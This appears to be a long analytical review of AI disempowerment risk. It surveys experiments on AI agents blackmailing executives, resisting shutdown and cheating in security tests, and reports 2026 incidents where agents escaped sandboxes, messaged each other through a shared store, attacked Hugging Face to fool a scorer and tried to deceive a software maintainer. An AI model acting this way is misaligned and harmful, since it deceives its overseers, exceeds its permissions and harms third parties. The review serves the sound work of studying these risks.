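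Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and payments for labour have stayed around 60% of it for over a century. A café can sell coffee because its customers have money, which most of them earn by doing work that somebody needs. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but a person must still know what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people at that kind of judgment too. Wages would then disappear, and businesses would produce for whoever still had money to spend.

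Governments depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler has to worry that soldiers will refuse an order to fire on a crowd. If a state gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines, it has less reason to care what its citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those funded by oil, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that create and pass on ideas among themselves would weaken this limit. The best example so far is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and posts about it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could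 then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it did little harm.

Using one of these systems to repair another can worsen the problems in the first. Suppose that workers lose their wages, and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This would solve the economic problem but make the political one worse, because citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state would no longer depend on them for its revenue.

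Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food, land or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them. Aligning each AI system with its user would not prevent either, because both could happen while every system did exactly what its user asked.

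This mechanism is coherent, but the comparison with oil states is weaker evidence for it than it first appears. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Institutions that people build before they lose their economic leverage may survive the loss, at least for a while. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation becomes an existential catastrophe only when no realistic way back remains. People might keep a way back by retaining the right to overrule the systems, the means to replace them, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that automated surveillance and policing could make protest useless. That may be true, but it needs its own evidence.

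"Gradual Disempowerment" assumes very capable machines. Businesses and governments would replace people on the scale it describes only if AI did almost everything better or more cheaply. The paper therefore supports the view that the danger doesn't require a machine to seize power, but not the view that capability makes little difference.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues on sociological grounds against scenarios of this kind, which he says describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Their feedback loops all make things worse, whereas real societies also produce strikes, bans, political movements and open conflict. People respond to what they think a technology means as well as to what it does. A bank can collapse because its customers believe it will, and fear of AI could similarly change politics long before AI has replaced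 most workers. Jedlička calls such a rupture a "social singularity".

Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and organise, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. The disagreement is about timing. Opposition has the best chance while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. Jedlička's historical cases come from such periods, so they give good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but much less reason to expect that people could reverse the loss once it was nearly complete. He does not show that opposition would succeed, only that it would probably change the course of events.

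In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that makes better decisions than people do about work, food, relationships and votes, and always acts in their interest. He argues that people would still gradually lose something essential, the ability to decide for themselves. He compares the outcome to placing the whole human race under a conservatorship, the arrangement in which a court appoints a guardian for someone who cannot manage their own affairs.

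Krook says that deciding for oneself would become illogical if it led to worse outcomes. But he also holds that no reward can compensate for the loss of autonomy, and if so, people could quite reasonably accept somewhat worse outcomes to keep deciding for themselves. His prediction therefore depends on people undervaluing their autonomy, and his main support for this is a general observation that they give up liberty for convenience. The loss would also have to be permanent to count as existential. Deskilling could help make it permanent, since people who had forgotten how to run things could not easily take over again.

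A catastrophe could also happen without people handing over any authority. The makers of the Stuxnet worm chose its goals and planned how it would sabotage centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. An intelligence agency could use a far more capable system in the same way, deciding for itself at every stage what to attack and when to hide. If a small group used such a system to gain permanent control over everyone else, nearly all of humanity would lose power, even though the machine had little autonomy. Keeping humans in charge of such systems is therefore not enough to prevent catastrophe.

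### Whether people can refuse

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can freely choose to stop handing over authority, the obvious remedy if that authority is the source of the danger. They expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to lose business to those that don't, and countries that rely on human officials and soldiers to fall behind their rivals. A simple game between two rivals, A and B, illustrates the problem. The numbers are invented. Higher is better, and A's result comes first.

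| | B keeps human approval | B delegates to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates to AI** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps human approval, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping it too. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by keeping human approval. Delegating is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both delegate and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept human approval.

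One might expect the prospect of a catastrophe to make them stop. Suppose that when both delegate, there is a probability *r* of a disaster that each of them scores at −98. The expected result for each is then:

2 × (1 − *r*) − 98 × *r* = 2 − 100*r*

If B delegates, A still does better by delegating as long as its expected result is more than 1, which requires *r* to be below 1%. With *r* at 0.5%, both would accept a 1 in 200 chance of disaster for an expected result of 1.5, half of what they could have had safely. If *r* is above 1%, a rival who sees the other delegate does better to hold back. The decision to delegate therefore depends heavily on what the rivals believe about the risk, and a competitor eager to delegate may well underestimate it.

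In the game, they could escape if delegating carried an extra penalty of more than 1 point, because keeping human approval would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. A regulator can impose such a penalty on companies within one country, which is roughly the kind of brake Narayanan and Kapoor describe. No regulator has that power between countries, so each side would need some way to check that the other still required human approval.

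The results in the table depend on delegation bringing an advantage, which an unreliable system may not provide. Hospitals that relied on Epic's sepsis tool, for example, received many false alerts. If an unreliable system lowers the result for whoever delegates first from 4 to below 3, both sides can keep human approval because neither gains by delegating first. As systems improve, the incentive to delegate returns. The pressure to give machines authority therefore depends on their capability, even though people make every decision to delegate.

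### Limiting autonomy by design

Some researchers want to rule out fully autonomous AI agents before competition makes them attractive. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank agents by how much the model decides about what a program does. The scale runs from a model that only processes text inside a fixed program to one that writes and runs new code without constraints that people have set in advance. The researchers, who worked at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. They therefore favor building agents that leave some control with a person.

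The main difficulty is that a person can keep formal control while exercising very little of it. Claude Code users, for example, approve the vast majority of permission prompts, and the approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully they check. A rule that requires human control would have to specify what the reviewer checks and how much time and information they have. Such review slows the agent down, which gives competitors a reason to avoid it, so the rule would also have to be enforced.

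In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a highly capable system that would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the answers are. Developers would train it to explain the world, whereas they train current chatbots to imitate or please people. It could speed up research and act as a guardrail for AI agents, by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

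Besides the worry that users would build agents out of such a system, the most serious objection is that giving advice can confer a great deal of influence. Wiener's enslaved philosopher only gave advice. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still make the formal decisions, but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. The Trump administration's tariffs may already be a small example. AI Futures Project recalls media reports that the tariff rates matched what four popular AI models recommended when people asked them how to calculate a tariff policy. The government denied using AI, and the resemblance alone doesn't prove that it did. But if it did, a chatbot's answer influenced world trade even though no AI system had authority over tariffs.

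Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. The philosopher steered his master because he had wishes of his own, and a system without goals would have no reason to slant its answers. If the design works, it removes deliberate manipulation, but not mistakes or the dependence that Dennett and Krook worry about. A minister who cannot judge an answer and always follows it has given up the decision, even if the adviser has no goals. A Scientist AI used as a guardrail would also have authority, because its estimate would determine whether an agent's action went ahead. People would still have to choose the threshold, check the estimates against what happened, and keep the ability to overrule them.

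## Experiments that test what AI agents do with more capability or more freedom

Researchers have begun giving AI agents jobs in fictional companies and simulated networks to test whether stronger models exceed their permissions more often, and how much an agent's conduct depends on what people let it do. They usually change the model or the wording of its orders but keep its tools the same, so there is much more evidence about the effects of capability than about the effects of authority.

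### How long a task an agent can complete

Anyone who claims that stronger models behave worse needs a measure of strength. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task several times without help. From the results METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

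P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. With an *h* of two hours and a β of 1, the agent would complete about 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. These rates are averages across tasks, and an agent can consistently complete some tasks of a given length while consistently failing others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

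The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can finish, though people often take it for the time an agent can run alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. The horizon also differs from autonomy because it estimates what an agent could finish if users let it work. The 45-minute Claude Code sessions show how long some users let an agent work.

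In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR has also revised lower values slightly. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, with results mostly within the earlier margins of error, and METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026.

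The tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with clear instructions and a computer can score them. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. The tasks cover engineering and hacking but not persuasion or military strategy, all of which Carlsmith lists as sources of power. A long horizon is therefore good evidence that an agent can do long technical work, but rather weak evidence about its power in general.

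### Blackmail and shutdown in fictional companies

Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) let 16 models from several developers read all of a fictional company's email and send their own messages without approval. In the best-known version, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

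Lynch and colleagues varied the model, the threat of replacement, and whether the company's plans conflicted with the goal they had given the model. In a related scenario about leaking secrets, they removed both the threat and the conflict, and only one model leaked anything, in 1% of runs. The agents' access to email stayed the same throughout. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of the announcement, in which Anthropic says that models from every major provider it tested showed some willingness to do harm "when given sufficient autonomy". But Lynch and colleagues can't show how much the autonomy contributed, because they did not compare these agents with ones that needed approval for each email, which would have let a reviewer stop the blackmail.

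In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research reported a simpler test. They gave thirteen models a series of short problems and, partway through, told each model that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. In some conditions, models resisted up to 97% of the time despite instructions not to interfere with the shutdown.

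The wording of those instructions greatly affected how often models resisted. In an early version of the test, OpenAI's o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs when it was not told to allow the shutdown and in 7 of 100 when it was, with the same tools in both cases. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models were mostly trying to finish their assigned task, and that the resistance they had studied disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. Schlatter and colleagues responded by testing clearer and stronger wordings, which reduced resistance in many models but did not eliminate it in all.

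*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but takes most of the results from twelve of the thirteen models as evidence that such resistance is not widespread. It also distinguishes the finding that some systems resist from the claim that matters for existential risk, which is that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. A model skipping a shutdown to finish some short problems is very weak evidence for that claim.

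### Whether the scenarios were contrived

Critics object that researchers designed these situations to produce bad behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues (2025) complained that much of this research was anecdotal and lacked clear hypotheses and proper control conditions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also notes in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* that researchers find the behaviour by searching for it. A 96% blackmail rate in a scenario designed to elicit blackmail therefore cannot be used to estimate how often AI agents will blackmail people in ordinary office use.

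Anthropic had conceded much of this when it published the study. It said it had closed off the harmless ways for the models to reach their goals, and that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. It argued that a safeguard that fails in an artificial situation has still failed, and that developers should find this out before they give agents more freedom. This is a fair defence of the study as a safety test, but it does not show why the models acted as they did.

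Some models may also have treated the situation as fiction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This makes it hard to dismiss the blackmail as role-play. However, the researchers did not control what the model believed, and a model might call a situation real because it had already begun to take it seriously.

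A group mostly at AISI then tried to answer the critics with a better experiment. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) first explains how the usual method misleads. Suppose a model behaves well in a scenario where someone threatens to replace it. Researchers rewrite the scenario until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat, and the model misbehaves less often. Some of that drop would have happened whatever they removed, because they had picked a wording that was unusually effective at producing misbehaviour.

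The experiment varied 12 factors independently in 11 scenarios, with 23 models and about 629,000 runs. Six factors were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent that works out how to reach its goals. These included a threat to the model, a conflict between its goals and people's, human review of its actions, and whether misbehaving would achieve anything. The other six included instructions to act independently or consult people, and irrelevant material in the model's inbox. The misbehaviour was often mild, such as hiding a message that recommended cancelling the AI system.

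The group modelled the odds of misbehaviour as follows, where *b* is a baseline for each model and scenario, and each *c* is the effect of one factor:

odds = exp(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂)

Using odds makes changes in rare and common behaviour comparable. Rises from 1% to 2% and from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds, although the first is a rise of 1 percentage point and the second is 17.

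Strategic and non-strategic factors explained about equal shares of the behaviour, and the strategic share did not clearly rise or fall with capability, which the group ranked mainly by METR's time horizons. A stated goal, a goal that conflicted with people's, and instructions about acting independently were among the largest influences. Whether the misbehaviour would work made little difference. This is some evidence against instrumental convergence as an explanation of these models' behaviour, since an agent that calculates consequences should not take an action that achieves nothing. But the prompts only hinted at whether the misbehaviour would work, and the models may have missed it.

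More capable models reacted more strongly to a goal conflict, but much of the effect came from recent Claude models in a scenario where the user wanted an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. In the transcripts with a conflict, these models often asked the user for clarification before sending the email, and the scoring counted this as misbehaviour.

Misbehaviour also seems hard to produce in the newer models in the study, up to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw none in the first versions of the scenarios and had to revise them to get any. Some of the newest Claude models often remarked that they were probably in a test, so it is unclear how far their good behaviour would carry over to a real office.

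### Rule-breaking in British security tests

AISI has also measured how often models break the rules in tests that don't involve an invented threat or scandal. In its cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated network, and the rules limit what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it is forbidden or out of scope and the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal.

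AISI tested five models, and all of them tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), and the older GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found no clear trend with capability and attributes much of the variation to differences in training. This counts against the simple prediction that stronger models break rules more often, but five models are too few to rule out a moderate trend, and AISI's automated monitor may have missed some cases.

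AISI also points out that the danger could rise even if the rate of cheating stays steady, because a more capable model may find shortcuts that do more damage or are harder to detect. Asking the models afterwards is little help, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Cheating also makes capability harder to measure, and AISI reports that it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

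Those tests involved simulated networks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The same month, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI gave the agents live internet access and turned off the filters that developers use to block cyber misuse, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities.

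In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI's counts allow a breakdown by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

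The agents had access to far more than they were authorized to attack. According to OpenAI, AISI meant them to attack only the simulated network and named several systems as out of scope, but never told them what they were allowed to do on the internet. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets.

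Access alone does not explain the incident. Five of the seven models did nothing of the kind in 44 runs, and AISI says it had considered internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations of models. The incident therefore fits the view that capability and access are dangerous in combination, but it is thin evidence for that view. Most of the 17 Mythos 5 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents used what an earlier one had left behind, so the nine runs are not all independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not finish the task within the rules. But agents sometimes went out of scope even with correct instructions, and AISI does not yet know when they understood that the people were real.

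### Why two models are too few

AISI then used a full simulation, where an agent could misbehave without affecting anyone. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, with the cyber filters switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. A supply-chain attack compromises software that its victims rely on. AISI says this kind of activity was more frequent than in previous OpenAI models.

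In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra behaved better than Sol. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned and better at staying within its authorised scope, and its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time in one test, and Astra never did. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and Socket sells protection against supply-chain attacks. But both sets of results could well be right, because a model can learn to respect a boundary in the situations its developers train on and still cross it in others.

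Even if every test agreed, a comparison of Astra and Sol could not isolate the effect of capability. OpenAI also changed Astra's training data and how it graded the model's behaviour. With only two models, the difference between them could come from either of these changes or from Astra's greater capability.

The way of counting can also mix willingness with skill. If a run counts only when the attack succeeds, then:

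share of runs counted = share in which the model tries × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose both models tried to break the rules in 30% of runs. If Sol succeeded in 21% of its attempts and Astra in 97%, their success rates across all runs would be 6.3% and about 29%, very close to the reported figures. Both models would then be equally inclined to break the rules, but Astra would be better at it. Alternatively, Astra might try nearly five times as often as Sol and succeed at the same rate. A developer would need different remedies in these two cases, so such tests should report attempts and successes separately.

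### Influence without authority

An agent that can persuade people to act for it can affect the world without having any permissions itself. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI systems and people in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, relative to a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

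| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had picked the topics they expected to argue best, researched them for about eight hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI beat them, and it beat them again after coaching in which they practised against it and saw what it would have written in their place.

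AI also persuaded people to give money to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by about 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence.

These systems had no power over the participants, so this is good evidence for Wiener's point that an adviser can have influence without authority. It also undermines the suggestion that AI will not become meaningfully better than people at persuasion, at least in text conversations between strangers.

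The most useful result for the wider debate is that the AI's lead over coached debaters depended on the length and speed of its messages, which people can limit. Without limits, the AI replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about a minute and a half to reply with 54. When the researchers held the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

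Accuracy seemed to matter much less than quantity. Participants largely failed to notice false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones. Someone whose job is to supervise an AI system might be more careful, but the result is a bad sign for any safeguard that relies on people to judge what the system tells them.

The effects also faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fundraising chats showed no detectable effect. A lasting change in public opinion would probably take repeated conversations, which require access to people's attention. A system that needs a password has to persuade someone only once. But getting an employee to break a security rule is very different from changing a stranger's view of a policy, and Hackenburg and colleagues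 did not test it. The volunteer who turned down the Mythos 5 agent's code is one example of how people can refuse when checking is their job.

### Varying capability and permissions independently

None of these experiments changed both an agent's capability and its permissions while holding the rest constant. The simplest version would use a weaker and a stronger model, give each of them narrow permissions in some runs and wide permissions in others, and count how often a specified harm occurs. The three views of where the danger lies predict different results, illustrated here with invented percentages:

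| If the danger depends on | Weaker, narrow | Weaker, wide | Stronger, narrow | Stronger, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 2% | 3% | 30% | 32% |
| Authority | 2% | 30% | 3% | 32% |
| Both together | 2% | 4% | 4% | 40% |

Researchers would have to count the same harm in every run, such as the loss of a customer's files. If they counted unauthorised actions instead, wider permissions would lower the total, because deleting a file is no longer unauthorised once someone has allowed it. They would also have to vary what an agent can access separately from what it is allowed to use, because they can test whether a stronger model takes something forbidden only in runs where it is able to.

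Capability is harder to vary cleanly than permissions, because two models of different capability nearly always differ in training too. One solution is to use a single model and limit how much computing it can use. AISI has found that raising this limit changes an agent's measured capability, so a lower limit could stand in for a weaker model with the same training. The substitute would be imperfect, because an agent that can use more computing also has more opportunities to go wrong.

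The experiment would need more than 400 independent runs of each combination to reliably distinguish a harm that occurs in 5% of runs from one that occurs in 10%. AISI's July test had 122 runs across seven models.

*Propensity Inference* comes closest to testing both capability and freedom. It tested 23 models and varied their circumstances independently. Telling an agent to act independently or to consult people had one of the larger effects at every level of capability. But this instruction changed only what the agent read, not its tools, and no person or program was in place to block its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues have published their code, so another group could replace the instruction to consult people with an approval step that the agent cannot skip, then retest the same models.

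## Cases in 2026 where AI agents went beyond what they were permitted to do

In July 2026, AISI's agents reached the live internet because AISI had connected them to it. The same month, OpenAI's agents reached it from a test environment meant to keep them offline, then broke into another company's servers. The OpenAI incident is the best-documented case so far of AI agents taking access that nobody had given them.

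### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments with no direct internet access, and could install software from an internal company store. Like AISI, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block hacking.

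Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions clearly allowed the agents to use only the specified flaw. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in the software store and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

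Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one underlying machine, and copied four private code repositories. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about the same size. Without knowing how many agents OpenAI launched with each model, we can't tell which model's agents were more likely to attack.

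OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for the solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out within hours how to generate the correct string for any task. The agents had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the string. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the strings they already had.

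The evidence for this motive comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% were mainly looking for information on the scorer, and about 30% for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. But Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, classify the transcripts, and they did not have time to check its labels in detail. They also found the two motives hard to separate, though with either one the agents were trying to pass a test dishonestly.

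This is better evidence for instrumental convergence than the blackmail experiments, because nobody designed the situation to produce the behavior. The agents collected passwords, internet access and control of servers because these seemed useful for getting a good score. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a general interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. However, some agents agreed to risk or end their own runs so that others could learn from the result, which doesn't fit a simple drive for self-preservation but is consistent with Bostrom's version of the thesis.

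### Three causes of one attack

The models found flaws in the software store that its developer did not know about, and combined them with weaknesses at Hugging Face. A less capable agent with the same goal would probably have stayed in its sandbox.

Human mistakes gave the agents a reason to look for a way out and much of what they needed to find one. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The shared software store let supposedly isolated agents see one another's activity, and Hugging Face users had left working credentials exposed on the internet.

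OpenAI also missed several chances to intervene. Agents had left notes for one another in the store since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged this activity, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after a crash, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the store. Staff rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' message board.

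The third cause was that the agents knowingly exceeded their instructions. Ambiguous orders don't explain this attack, though they may explain much of the shutdown resistance in Palisade's experiments. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and another wrote that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. One agent did decide against joining what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access. But Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

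Training had probably encouraged this. OpenAI found that the research model had sometimes been rewarded for getting around a task's limits, and that it did so more often as training went on. The company later reran ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products, and the tendency to break into outside systems fell more than a hundredfold. These are preliminary results from a company with an interest in showing that its products are safe. If they hold up, the way a company deploys a model can greatly change its behavior without making it less capable.

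Hugging Face detected the intruder itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers, after an alert about activity on its systems led staff to credentials that Hugging Face recognised.

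By then the attack was over. Many of the agents had stopped running early on 12 July, though Wijk and colleagues could not determine why, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. According to HCC's *Californie klaagt OpenAI aan na reeks cyberincidenten met AI-agenten* (2026), the company's whole security team then spent two weeks dealing with the consequences.

The July attack seriously harmed one company, but it was far from an existential catastrophe. The agents still ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. We can't infer from the July attack whether people would recover from that.

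### Smaller incidents with different causes

In July, Anthropic also admitted that its models had broken into real organisations during tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes incidents involving federal websites over the summer. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises a lawsuit that includes a further case, from an OpenAI training run in September.

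| Case | Task | Permission given | Access in fact | Harm | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Break into a test program through a set flaw | Attack that program and install software | The internet, Hugging Face's servers and OpenAI's own systems | Private code and some internal data copied | Hugging Face caught the intruder, and OpenAI later traced it |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Cybersecurity tests | Attack test systems | Real organisations' systems | Three organisations breached; a malicious package ran on 15 systems | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July |
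| US government websites, summer | Search for information | Gather information from the sites | Developer keys to government data | No non-public information apparently disclosed; some public information reposted elsewhere | OpenAI disclosed its review of the incidents on 25 September |
| OpenAI training run, 20 September | A training task | Work without internet access | Limited internet access | Agent used an outside chatbot | OpenAI detected it within minutes |

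Misconfigured tests gave Anthropic's models a route to the three organisations, but the models also needed some skill to get malicious software onto other people's computers. It is less clear whether they knowingly exceeded their instructions, because an agent in a misconfigured test may mistake a real company for a practice target. If so, the remedy is to check the network before the test begins, since better instructions or training would help little. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of unauthorised access in September.

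Capability seems to have mattered least in the cases involving government websites. In the Securities and Exchange Commission case, agents found public information and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. A fairly weak model could have done this. Condon also reports a more serious claim by Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, that agents apparently from OpenAI tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed the claim.

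In the September case, the agent used a configuration error to exceed its permissions. California's lawsuit alleges that the run continued for two hours after OpenAI's systems detected the behaviour, because nothing stopped it automatically and no human reviewer had yet intervened. If so, people were formally on the loop, but their supervision was too slow to be effective. Wiener's point that people must know in time when to stop a machine applies here, although the consequences were trivial.

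### What a pause restricts

OpenAI responded to the September incident with an unusually broad halt. The company said it was pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Condon counts this as OpenAI's second halt in three months. The first followed the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI shut down the research model and, as Axios reported in August, paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release.

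Halting tool use immediately takes away existing models' access and authority to act, without changing their capability. Pausing training keeps the next model from becoming more capable but doesn't weaken existing ones. OpenAI did both at once in September. The two measures also overlap, because much of the training consists of letting agents work with tools, and the agent that escaped was in training at the time. We therefore can't tell from the pause which restriction did more to prevent further incidents.

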